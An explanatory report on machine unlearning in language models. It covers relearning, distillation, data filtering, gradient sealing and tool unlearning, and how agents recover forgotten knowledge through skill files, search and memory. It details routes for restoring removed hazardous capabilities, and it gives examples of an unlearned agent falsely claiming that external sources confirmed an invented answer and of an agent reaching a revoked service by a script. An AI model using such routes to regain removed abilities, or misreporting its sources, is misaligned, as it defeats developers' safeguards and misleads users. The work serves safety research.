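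This range probably understates how much of the skill remained. Before training on in-check moves, every model went through 30 warm-up steps on positions where the king was not in check. By the end of the warm-up, 26 of the 52 models that had once had the skill were already at the 60% level, so the 5-to-20 range comes only from the other 26. The models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered especially fast. Within 12 warm-up steps, legal replies received 81% to 91% of the probability that these models divided between legal replies and moves that left the king under attack. In the models that never had the skill, this share changed by less than 3 percentage points.

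A developer could therefore restore an unlearned ability by accident. If the accounting firm fine-tuned its unlearned model on bookkeeping, some of the tax ability might return. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Deep Ignorance* with Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Its effect on biology questions wore off rapidly when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

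This kind of recovery isn't inevitable. Marosi and Antal also tested models that write molecules as strings of characters, where the target skill was closing a ring of atoms. Models that had never had the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as the others to acquire it. But models unlearned with representation misdirection still gave the correct closing character a probability of at most 0.09 after 240 more steps without ring closures.

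On web text, the target was subject–verb agreement, and the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7. Models that had the skill removed still did better at agreement than models that never had it, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the removal was more thorough. In one attempt, gradient ascent lowered the probabilities of both "is" and "are" but barely changed the model's choice between them, which left the skill in place.

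### Related positions support the missing skill

Chess models that had never learned in-check moves also learned them quickly once those moves returned to the training data. From the most advanced checkpoints, they needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the preparatory steps. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that a removed capability left a residue, unless a model that never had the capability learns it noticeably more slowly.

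Marosi and Antal tested whether the rest of the chess training had specifically prepared the models to learn to escape check. They taught the same checkpoints a scrambled rule that was just as hard for an untrained model to learn. The checkpoints needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so the other positions had taught them something specific about escaping check.

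Some of this came from closely related positions. Even when a king is not in check, a player may not move a piece that is shielding it from attack. The researchers measured how much the rest of the training data contributes to the skill with a quantity they call corpus support, τ:

τ ÷ (1 + τ) = never-had model's odds of a legal reply ÷ fully trained model's odds

Leaving out the related king-safety positions as well lowered τ by 63%. Leaving out random groups containing 28.7% and 15.7% of positions lowered it by 33% and 19%, respectively. For example, suppose that at one position a fully trained model has 50-to-1 odds in favor of choosing a legal reply and a never-had model has even odds, so τ is about 0.020. Cutting τ by 63% would lower the never-had model's chance of a legal reply from 50% to about 27%.

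The estimate comes from 9.7-million-parameter models with two random seeds, but it helps explain why collateral damage is hard to avoid. The related material provides part of the support for the target skill, and the model also needs it for legitimate play, so a developer must either leave that support in place or give up useful training. Developers could face the same choice when removing virology knowledge.

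### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues' result with random weights suggests that distilling an unlearned model into a new one could slow relearning. In distillation, the new model, called the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the existing one, the teacher. The teacher's outputs no longer demonstrate what it unlearned, and the student starts without the weights that held the residue. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

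Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce this, the researchers developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Adding noise to the model changes each weight w to (1 − α)w + αβN, where N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Raising α makes the model slower to relearn the removed capability, but repairing the model also takes longer.

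At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small models that unlearned Korean or multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to each step, so the real saving in compute could be small or nonexistent.

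The repair can also leave some damage. In the small-model tests, the researchers stopped it once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks. With Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. Distillation also can't repair imprecise unlearning, because the student learns from a teacher that has already lost some of the abilities it was meant to keep.

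### Filtering the data before training

Filtering training data keeps the knowledge out of the weights from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might teach hazardous biology. Their basic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

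The filtered models showed no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the unlearning baselines withstood. However, the strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may have effects that standard benchmarks don't show. The tests used multiple-choice and similar questions. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

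Removing individual tokens from training data discards less harmless text than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their best version replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and excluded them from the training loss. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject, and had no visible effect on more distant ones.

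The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model knew at the end of training, not how long the model would take to learn it. To restore a model's normal medical performance, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the subject, the filter and the unlearning method.

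Marosi and Antal's experiments suggest that filtering may achieve less as models improve. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models improved, but closing it took less data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Training the filtered model on unfiltered text closed half the gap. This took 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, and 28% as much Rust, counting the Rust that had slipped through the filter.

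Relearning also takes less training when the filter misses some of the target data. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the in-check moves needed a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had trained on none. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are only about 0.055% of the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't very much, but they expect collecting good hazardous text to be a larger obstacle than the computing required.

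### Gradient sealing

Gradient sealing tries to get some of this resistance without retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, target the gates in a model's layers, which let a signal through or nearly shut it off depending on their input. When the input is strongly negative, small changes to it barely affect the output, so training has little effect on the weights that feed the gate. The method has three stages:

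1. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and records which gates' inputs rise.
2. The developer selects the gates with the largest rises and discards the copy.
3. Starting again from the original model, the developer trains it to push the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold, suppress forbidden answers and keep its normal performance.

The loss in the third stage is the usual unlearning objective plus a weighted sealing term:

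L_seal = average of max(0, u − b)²

Here u is a gate's input and b is the threshold. If b were −4, an input of −1 would add 3² = 9 to the average, and an input of −5 would add nothing.

The procedure takes little compute. For WMDP, it required briefly training the copy and making 80 updates of 16 examples each. But the improvement over ordinary unlearning was small. After 125 steps of further training on hazardous biology text, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 34.8% for RMU and 65.4% with no defense. In cybersecurity, it scored 30.2%, compared with 31.1% for the best competing method. RMU did slightly better than sealing on the study's two other biology measures.

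Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts they had never seen about TOFU's fictitious authors. Sealing beat most other methods but sometimes gave very little protection. When the defender and the attacker used different questions about the same authors, a sealed Qwen3.5-9B model reproduced 92.9% of the answers by the study's measure after five rounds of training, compared with 90.9% for the undefended model. When both used the same questions, which a real developer can't count on, the sealed model reproduced 45.1% and the undefended model 90.9%.

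The name "sealing" also somewhat overstates the effect. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method made the selected gates only about 24% less sensitive on forbidden text, and 11% less sensitive on text it was meant to leave alone. In the main comparisons, the researchers adjusted every method to lose no more than 5% of the original model's general performance. Three sealed models could still learn economics from ordinary fine-tuning.

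### What each method costs and who can use it

The table compares compute with the amount needed to train the model from scratch. The studies used different models and tests, so the entries on resistance give only a rough ranking.

| Method | Training compute | Data to label | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | Far below 1% | Forget and retain sets | Usually low |
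| Gradient sealing | Far below 1%, plus brief training of a copy | Forget and retain sets | Often slightly better than ordinary unlearning |
| Unlearning, then UNDO | 60–80% of the steps at its strongest setting | About 0.01% of the training data | Close to filtering in small models |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh model | About 100% | About 0.01% of the training data | Sometimes close to filtering |
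| Filtering before the first training run | Under 1% extra | All training data, by automatic filter | 1.5 to more than 10 times that of unlearning |
| Full retraining on filtered data | About 100%, plus the filter | All training data, by automatic filter | Same as filtering |

Filtering is therefore inexpensive for a model that hasn't been trained yet, but applying it to one already in use costs as much as full retraining. Similarly, developers often already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the larger model first would add little to the cost.

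Ordinary unlearning, gradient sealing and UNDO can all start from a deployed model, but only someone with access to its weights can apply them, which for a closed model means the developer. Anyone can change their own copy of an open-weight model, though UNDO also needs a large amount of suitable training text. Filtering and full retraining require the original training data, or a substitute, and the resources to train a model from scratch. An accounting firm that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to do any of this.

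A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user to a version without the capability. If it has published the weights, the old copies stay in use, much as installed skills remain after a registry removes them. Anyone who downloads the new version can also train it further, so resistance to relearning matters most for open-weight models. Outsiders can try to restore the capability in a closed model only if the company offers fine-tuning, but the company's own later training could still bring it back.

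## Unlearning the use of a single tool

Developers can also aim unlearning at something much narrower than virology or cybersecurity. In *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) tried to remove models' ability to use particular tools while keeping their ability to use the rest. Their method, ToolDelete, is the published unlearning work most similar to deleting one skill file, because it targets a learned way of doing something. It reduced use of the target tools below that of a model retrained without them, but the models could still use those tools some of the time.

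### Why a model keeps calling a withdrawn tool

To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs as text in a set format. The harness reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result. Some models learn to write these calls from a description in the prompt. Others are also trained on thousands of example requests paired with the correct calls, which makes them more likely to write a particular call after a particular kind of request.

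Suppose the tax agent's supplier trained its model on calls to a filing service, and the firm later drops that service because of a security flaw. The firm can remove the service from the harness, but this doesn't change the model's weights. When a client asks the agent to submit a return, the model may still write the old call. The harness will probably respond with an error, and the agent may then retry, give up or wrongly tell the client that the return has been filed. Some harnesses prevent the old call by letting the model name only tools on the current list.

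This kind of leftover habit is usually a nuisance. It becomes a security problem if the agent can reach the service another way, such as through a command line, or if someone runs the same model in a harness that still offers the tool.

### The three aims and how ToolDelete pursues them

Cheng and Amiri state their aims with a function g(f, t), which stands for how much model f knows about tool t. They compare three versions of a model: f₀ before any tool training, f after it, and f′ after unlearning. The aims are roughly

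target tools: average of g(f₀, t) − g(f′, t) ≥ 0

other tools: average of g(f, t) − g(f′, t) ≈ 0

general tasks: average of g(f₀, t) − g(f′, t) ≈ 0

The first line requires the unlearned model to know no more about the target tools than the model did before tool training. It may know less, which suits a developer who wants to remove a dangerous tool. The second line requires it to handle the other tools as well as it did before unlearning, and the third requires it to keep general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

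For the first aim, ToolDelete gives the original model f₀ the requests paired with a target tool and records its answers. These show how the model would respond if it had never learned the tool. It then trains the unlearned model to give similar answers. For the second aim, it trains the model on examples of correct calls to the tools that should stay.

One version of the method does this by ordinary fine-tuning on the desired answers. The other uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. For a target tool, the preferred answer y₊ is the one without the tool and the rejected answer y₋ is the old call:

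L = −log σ(β · [log(p(y₊) ÷ p_ref(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) ÷ p_ref(y₋))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β controls how strongly the preference counts, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both models give the same probabilities, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22 if training makes the tool-free answer four times as likely and the old tool call a quarter as likely.

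For the third aim, ToolDelete adjusts the weights directly:

θ_final = θ′ + α · (θ₀ − θ_random)

The bracket is the difference between the original model's weights and those of an untrained network. This difference is meant to represent everything the model learned before tool training, so adding a small multiple of it should restore general ability without more training data. Because the addition changes every weight, it could in principle also weaken the unlearning, and a developer would need to retest whether the model can use the target tools.

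The combined training objective, as printed, appears to contain a sign error. It minimizes g(f₀, t) − g(f′, t) for the target tools, which would increase the model's knowledge of them. Both training procedures work to reduce that knowledge, so the error probably doesn't affect the results.

Tool unlearning doesn't require the original training examples, because a developer can generate new examples of the tool's use. Cheng and Amiri contrast this with removing a training record, which requires access to that record. This helps firms that fine-tune a supplier's model, since they may never have seen the data used to train it to use tools.

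### A lower score than a model that never had the tools

Cheng and Amiri tested ToolDelete on three datasets of tool calls and three open models, ToolAlpaca, ToolLLaMA and Gorilla, that other researchers had trained to use tools. They removed randomly chosen tools in some tests and tools from particular categories in others. No earlier method existed for this task, so they compared ToolDelete with retraining and with general unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. They report that ToolDelete preserved the models' knowledge of the remaining tools and their performance on general tasks.

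The retrained model is the never-had reference. It went through tool training again from the start, but without the target tools. In the main comparison, the scores on the target tools were:

| Model | Score on removed tools | Excess over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the tools | 38.5 | 0 |
| ToolDelete, first version | 30.5 | −8.0 |
| ToolDelete, second version | 28.7 | −9.8 |

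The reference model, which scored 38.5, could often use the target tools even though it had never trained on them, presumably because practice with other tools carried over. Tools tend to have similar formats, and a model that can call one weather service can probably work out another. Removing everything a model had learned from the target tools' examples would therefore still have left it with a good deal of ability to use them.

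ToolDelete's score on the deleted tool was 8 to 10 points lower than the retrained model's. A developer could regard that as a success if the tool is dangerous, but it is a failure by Yoon and colleagues' strict definition of unlearning. The gap arises partly because ToolDelete's first aim compares the unlearned model with one that had no tool training at all, which is a more demanding standard than a model trained on all the other tools.

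Even so, a score near 30 is too high for a security measure. If an insecure filing service must never receive client data, the firm can't rely on a model that still uses that service successfully in more than a quarter of tests.

Cheng and Amiri report that ToolDelete took 74.8% less training time than retraining. If retraining took 40 hours, ToolDelete would take about 10. But retraining here repeats only the tool training, starting from a model that already has its general abilities, so it takes far less compute than the full retraining needed to remove hazardous biology. A developer who still has the earlier model and the training examples might prefer to retrain, because the resulting model would contain nothing learned from the deleted examples.

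### Testing for traces of the training data

A low score on the target tools could mean that the model has lost the ability to use them or only that it has stopped showing that ability. Cheng and Amiri therefore added a membership inference test, which uses a model's behavior to estimate whether it was trained on certain data.

Their test, LiRA-Tool, adapts an existing one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). In LiRA, a tester trains a number of comparison models, known as shadow models, some with a given example and some without it. The tester measures how confidently each shadow model predicts the example, then checks which group the model under test resembles more:

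Λ = probability of the observed score if the example was in training ÷ probability of that score if it was not

A model could forget one recorded call to a tool and still make others, so testing a single example gives only weak evidence that it has unlearned the tool. Cheng and Amiri therefore generate synthetic samples about the tool, which LiRA-Tool uses to test for traces of tool-related data in general.

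Suppose shadow models average a score of 0.8 at predicting the filing service's calls if they trained on the service and 0.4 if they didn't, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the unlearned model scores 0.5, Λ is about 0.018, so that score is about 55 times as likely for a model that never trained on the service as for one that did. The tester would conclude that the training had left little trace.

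However, a model that has learned to avoid the subject also passes this test. A model that scores 0.1 is far below both groups but closer to the second, so Λ is almost zero. The tester cannot tell from Λ that the model behaves unlike any model that never had the tool. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses a different comparison that can detect this.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* counts unlearning as successful only if an attacker can't distinguish forgotten examples from examples the model has never seen. Unusually poor predictions on the forgotten examples would let an attacker identify them.

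The result also depends on the strength of the attack. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) applied a stronger attack to language models after unlearning. The attack's accuracy never fell below 80%, except when the forgotten data was random. A weaker attack would have made the unlearning look successful. The stronger attack takes an enormous amount of computation, because the tester has to train enough shadow models to estimate both groups' scores.

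Operators usually want to know whether an agent can use a tool. Even a perfect membership test would not show this, because it detects only whether the model still carries traces of training on the tool. The retrained model in the ToolDelete experiments had no such traces and still scored 38.5.

### Unlearning a tool compared with withdrawing access

Cheng and Amiri argue against removing a tool only from the prompt, because the model's parameters retain the ability to call it. They didn't test ToolDelete against removing the tool from a harness, so the comparison here is based on analysis, not experiment.

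An operator can withdraw a tool in two ways. Removing its description takes it off the list the harness offers the model. Revoking its credentials, such as a password or access key, makes the service reject the agent's requests. The table shows how each measure would probably affect four ways of using the old filing service.

| Attempt | Remove the description | Revoke the credentials | Unlearn the tool |
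|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the old call from habit | The call fails if the harness no longer has the tool | The service rejects the call | The agent writes the call less often |
| A user pastes the tool's instructions into the prompt | The call fails unless the agent has another route | The service rejects the call | May not stop it |
| The agent writes a script that contacts the service directly | Doesn't stop it | Stops it unless the agent finds another valid key | May not stop it |
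| Someone runs a copy of the model with their own account | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Makes it harder until they retrain the model or supply instructions |

Revoking the credentials is the strongest measure for a firm that controls its own agent, because it works regardless of what the model has learned. The operator can easily check it by sending a request with the old key and seeing whether the service refuses it. The check is still needed when another company runs the service because, as Xu and colleagues note, an outside party's acknowledgment of a removal request doesn't verify that the removal happened.

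Withdrawing a tool takes little effort. On the agent platform of the software company deepset, for example, a single request removes a tool from a workspace. According to deepset's *Delete Tool*, this can't be undone, and agents there can no longer use the tool. An administrator could presumably register the tool again, though, and the documented effect covers only that workspace. Unlearning a tool, by contrast, requires access to the model's weights, example calls for both that tool and the remaining ones, a training run, and tests of every capability the agent should keep.

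The two methods also differ in who can reverse them. An administrator can restore a tool's description, and whoever runs the service can issue a new key, but an ordinary user can do neither. Anyone with the unlearned weights can try to retrain the ability, and the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. An ordinary user might partly reverse the unlearning by describing the tool in a prompt, since the retrained model performed well with tools it had never trained on.

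Unlearning is more useful to a developer who releases a model and does not control the harness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, but for facts instead of tools, with an adversary who chooses both the prompts and the tools. Unlearning could also help a firm whose agent wastes time on calls that always fail. The firm could revoke access first, count the failed calls over a week or so, and ask the supplier to apply unlearning only if there are many.

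### Outdated functions in code

Withdrawing access does little about a common kind of outdated tool use, in which a coding model may keep writing calls to deprecated library functions, which the library's maintainers advise programmers to stop using. These functions need no credentials that could be revoked, and a program containing such a call may run months later on another computer.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests several unlearning methods on this problem. The table shows some of its results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model, with separate scores for producing deprecated and updated calls.

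| Method | Deprecated calls (lower is better) | Updated calls (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.90 | 19.95 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.95 | 4.04 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 5.06 | 35.76 |
| DPO | 10.24 | 28.63 |
| NPO | 12.86 | 28.11 |

Gradient ascent and SimNPO nearly eliminated the deprecated calls but also destroyed most of the model's ability to write the updated ones, which are the calls most similar to those being removed. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on examples to keep, removed almost as many deprecated calls and raised the score for updated calls by 15.81 points. A developer who compared the methods only on how well they removed deprecated calls would choose SimNPO and get a model that writes almost none of the updated ones.

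For a firm replacing an old procedure, the second column matters at least as much as the first. The tax agent has to stop using the old filing service and start using the new one, so a model that can no longer file returns at all is no help. The firm could also document the new function in a skill file, which costs less than unlearning and is easier to correct, but the agent might still use the old call when it doesn't open the file.

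## Unlearned models that recover information through tools and memory

An ordinary user might partly undo tool unlearning by describing the tool in a prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this weakness affects unlearning in general. Language models can learn from text in their context, so someone who supplies the lost knowledge can get a model to behave as if it had never lost it, a process the paper calls ununlearning.

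### Why a skill file can undo unlearning

In one example, a developer wants a model to forget tigers. The model knows a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. The developer can remove the definition of a tiger, but removing "big" or "striped" would damage what the model knows about zebras. Anyone can then restore the concept by telling the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

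The same sentence would work on a model that had never been trained on information about tigers. Unlearning could therefore produce an exact match for a model that never had the knowledge and still not prevent the behavior. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could still use hazardous information in a prompt.

A skill file can supply information that a model has unlearned, and the harness makes the file available to the model without any effort from the user. Suppose a developer makes a tax agent's model unlearn tax work but leaves a detailed skill file installed. If the file defines deductions and credits and lists every step, the agent can do the work using only reading and arithmetic, which the developer tried to preserve. A file that gives only the firm's rounding rule and worksheet order would restore much less.

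Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect filters to have limits too. They exclude privacy from their argument because a person may only want their data removed from the weights. They ran no experiments, so they show that ununlearning is possible but not how well it works on a particular model.

### Whether an unlearned model can still use the text

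Some unlearning methods damage a model's ability to use the text it is given. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six methods to make models forget the TOFU authors, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, every method lowered the score by at least 15.5%. NPO preserved much of the ability, but RMU left almost none. When they asked the RMU model how one author drew on his native Kuwait, it repeated the syllable "den".

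This failure is not a reliable way to block a dangerous skill file. RMU scrambles text that resembles the forget set, and these prompts contained the forget set's own answers, so a skill file that explains the same subject in other words might not trigger the failure.

Peng and colleagues regard the failure as a defect, because users may have a legitimate reason to supply the text, such as a question about their own records. They correct it with a third term in the unlearning loss:

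L = L_forget + λ_r · L_retain + λ_c · L_context

L_context is low when the unlearned model answers a prompt containing the forgotten fact as the original model did. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over three methods, the score with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Recall without the fact in the prompt changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average.

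This approach would suit a firm that wants its agent to stop using last year's procedure from memory but still be able to read old documents. It would be the wrong choice for hazardous knowledge, because it trains the model to use the text an attacker would supply.

### How NPO lowers the probability of an answer

The experiments with tools and memory rely heavily on NPO, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to fix a problem with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent keeps pushing an answer's probability down just as hard after the model has stopped giving that answer. In the paper's tests on TOFU, gradient ascent alone quickly reduced the model's general performance to zero, and the model produced gibberish.

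NPO minimizes

L_NPO = (2 ÷ β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

r = p(y) ÷ p_ref(y)

Here y is the unwanted answer, p(y) is its probability under the model in training, and p_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Apart from a constant factor, this is the DPO loss from the ToolDelete experiments without the preferred answer. The update for each example is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

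weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent. If β is 0.1 and each of the 20 tokens in an answer becomes a third as likely, r^β is 1/9 and the weight falls to 0.2. The smaller β is, the more slowly the weight falls, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, they got reasonable results even when unlearning half of the training data, while earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

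NPO doesn't specify what the model should say instead of the old answer, so the model may make something up. The loss also covers only the model's own answers to the forget questions, so it doesn't discourage the model from searching for the fact and repeating what it finds.

### Recovery through search

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of recovery in August 2026. They tested models alone and then as agents that could search the web, Wikipedia and local databases. They used two benchmarks. RWKU consists of questions about real public figures, scored by how much of the reference answer appears in the response. MUSE Books tests knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. The table gives scores on the forgotten material, where lower is better. The last column shows scores after a second stage of training.

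| Benchmark and model | Original, no tools | NPO, no tools | Original, with tools | NPO, with tools | NPO and second stage, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| RWKU, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

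On RWKU, NPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score without tools from 57.7 to 44.6, but the unlearned model scored 68.6 with tools. On MUSE Books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it back to 29.8.

These comparisons slightly exaggerate the failure, because tools help the original model too. When the original and unlearned models both had tools, NPO still lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's RWKU score by 6.0 points, a little under half of the 13.1-point drop without tools. The proportion on MUSE Books was similar. But NPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 29.9 points without tools and only 0.7 with them.

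The recovery came from the tools, not the agent format. When Chen and colleagues disabled the tools but kept the same harness, the unlearned 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 on RWKU, close to its score outside the harness.

The answers were easy to find because the local databases held summaries about the public figures and passages from the novels. Such easy access is realistic for famous people and popular books but not for a firm's private procedure. Retrieval also isn't always a failure. Chen and colleagues address cases where a developer must keep the model from disclosing something, whatever the source, but a developer who only had to remove a person's data from the weights might not object to an agent quoting a public web page.

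### Training an agent not to seek the answer

The second stage uses reinforcement learning in a simulated agent environment. The model attempts each question four times, and a separate language model reads the whole record, including the searches, and assigns a reward. For questions about the forgotten target, the rewards are:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Refused or gave an uninformative answer | +1.0 |
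| Gave an ambiguous answer with no clear leak | +0.3 |
| Searched for the target but exposed no answer | −0.5 |
| Brought target information into the record | −1.0 |
| Revealed the fact in its final answer | −2.0 |

Training reinforces attempts that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose four attempts earn +1.0 (a refusal), −0.5 (a search that exposed nothing), −1.0 and −2.0. The average is −0.625, so training strongly reinforces the refusal but also slightly reinforces the search. If a second refusal replaces the −1.0 attempt, the average rises to −0.125 and training discourages the search. On RWKU, the researchers tried to include at least two safe answers in each group.

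On other questions, the training rewards correct answers and penalizes unnecessary refusals. It also includes 80 unrelated tool tasks, such as checking a calendar, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether.

This lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's RWKU score from 68.6 to 47.5. Its score on neighboring knowledge (people and facts close to the target) fell from 60.6 to 55.8. That score also fell from 77.2 to 71.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but rose from 80.7 to 85.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the damage to neighboring knowledge isn't consistent across models.

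The second stage mainly counteracted the effect of the tools. With its tools disabled, the retrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.1, so tools now added only 2.4 points. Most of the remaining score came from knowledge that NPO had failed to suppress.

The agent still used a tool on 63.6% of the forget questions, down from 76.6%. In one example, it had to name the author of a story collection by H. P. Lovecraft. It searched a film database, failed to find the collection, and named Ramsey Campbell, claiming that "external knowledge" confirmed it. This counts as successful forgetting because the answer omits Lovecraft's name, but the user gets a confident false answer.

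The improvement carried over to search tools the model had not trained with, but it held up less well against direct instructions. The score rose from 47.5 to 59.6 with an added instruction to retrieve evidence before answering, and from 47.5 to 57.7 with one to copy the tool's output exactly. A skill file could give the agent either instruction every time the file loads. It could also contain the forgotten information itself, so the agent would have no search to avoid.

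The results also depend heavily on the model that assigns the rewards. The judge in the main experiment agreed with people on whether a reward should be positive, negative or zero in 83.3% of 72 cases. When the researchers trained with two less accurate judges in separate runs, the final RWKU scores were 53.1 and 60.0. The second stage took about two hours on their hardware, compared with 0.8 hours for NPO. Ordinary training on refusals took 1.1 hours but lowered the RWKU score only to 59.9.

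### What the AUBench results can show

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues introduced AUBench, which adds a memory store and a local search tool to the TOFU benchmark. They tested NPO, gradient difference and KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained material. The table averages results for all three methods over two 8-billion-parameter models.

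| What the agent had | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned model alone | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Memory | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| Search | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Memory and search | 20.6% | 39.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore access to forgotten information. But according to a note on their main figure, the memory and search stores contain no record of the forgotten author. This conflicts with their description of the search data as covering all 200 TOFU authors and all 4,000 facts.

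The scores fit the note better. Memory added about 22 points on retained authors but only 4 on forgotten ones, as one would expect if it held records only for the retained authors. In one example about a forgotten author, Raven Marais, the agent with search described a different author, Simon Makoni. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent with memory correctly said that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which could have come from a stored record or from knowledge left in the weights.

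If the note is right, the memory and search conditions show how unlearned models behave when their sources lack the answer, not whether the models can recover it. Scores could still rise a little, because the benchmark counts words shared with the reference answer, and records about other authors use similar phrases.

The largest increase is also hard to attribute to the stores. After KL minimization, Qwen3-8B's score on forgotten authors rose from 16.8% to 30.1% with memory and to 36.9% with memory and search. But with both available, it called the search tool on only 0.5% of the questions, so search results can't explain the extra 6.8 points. The change in the prompt may have mattered more than any information the agent found.

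The low scores with search don't show that forgetting succeeded either, because scores on retained authors also fell. Qwen gave empty answers to between 24% and 58% of questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning may leave a model unable to reconcile its stored knowledge with the search results. They didn't test the original models with the search tool, so the cause could equally be the tool or how the models used it.

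Memory recovered most of the Llama model's lost performance on questions about retained authors. NPO alone had cut its score on these questions from 50.2% to 34.4%, and adding memory raised it to 46.9%. A developer could therefore use a skill file or memory entry to repair some of the collateral damage from unlearning.

### When the weights restore a deleted memory

Information can also move from an agent's weights into its memory. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has had an entry deleted from its memory but still has the same information in its weights. The agent repeats the information during a later task and saves it as a new memory, which reverses the deletion. They call this backflow, and they use the same term when information returns from memory to the model.

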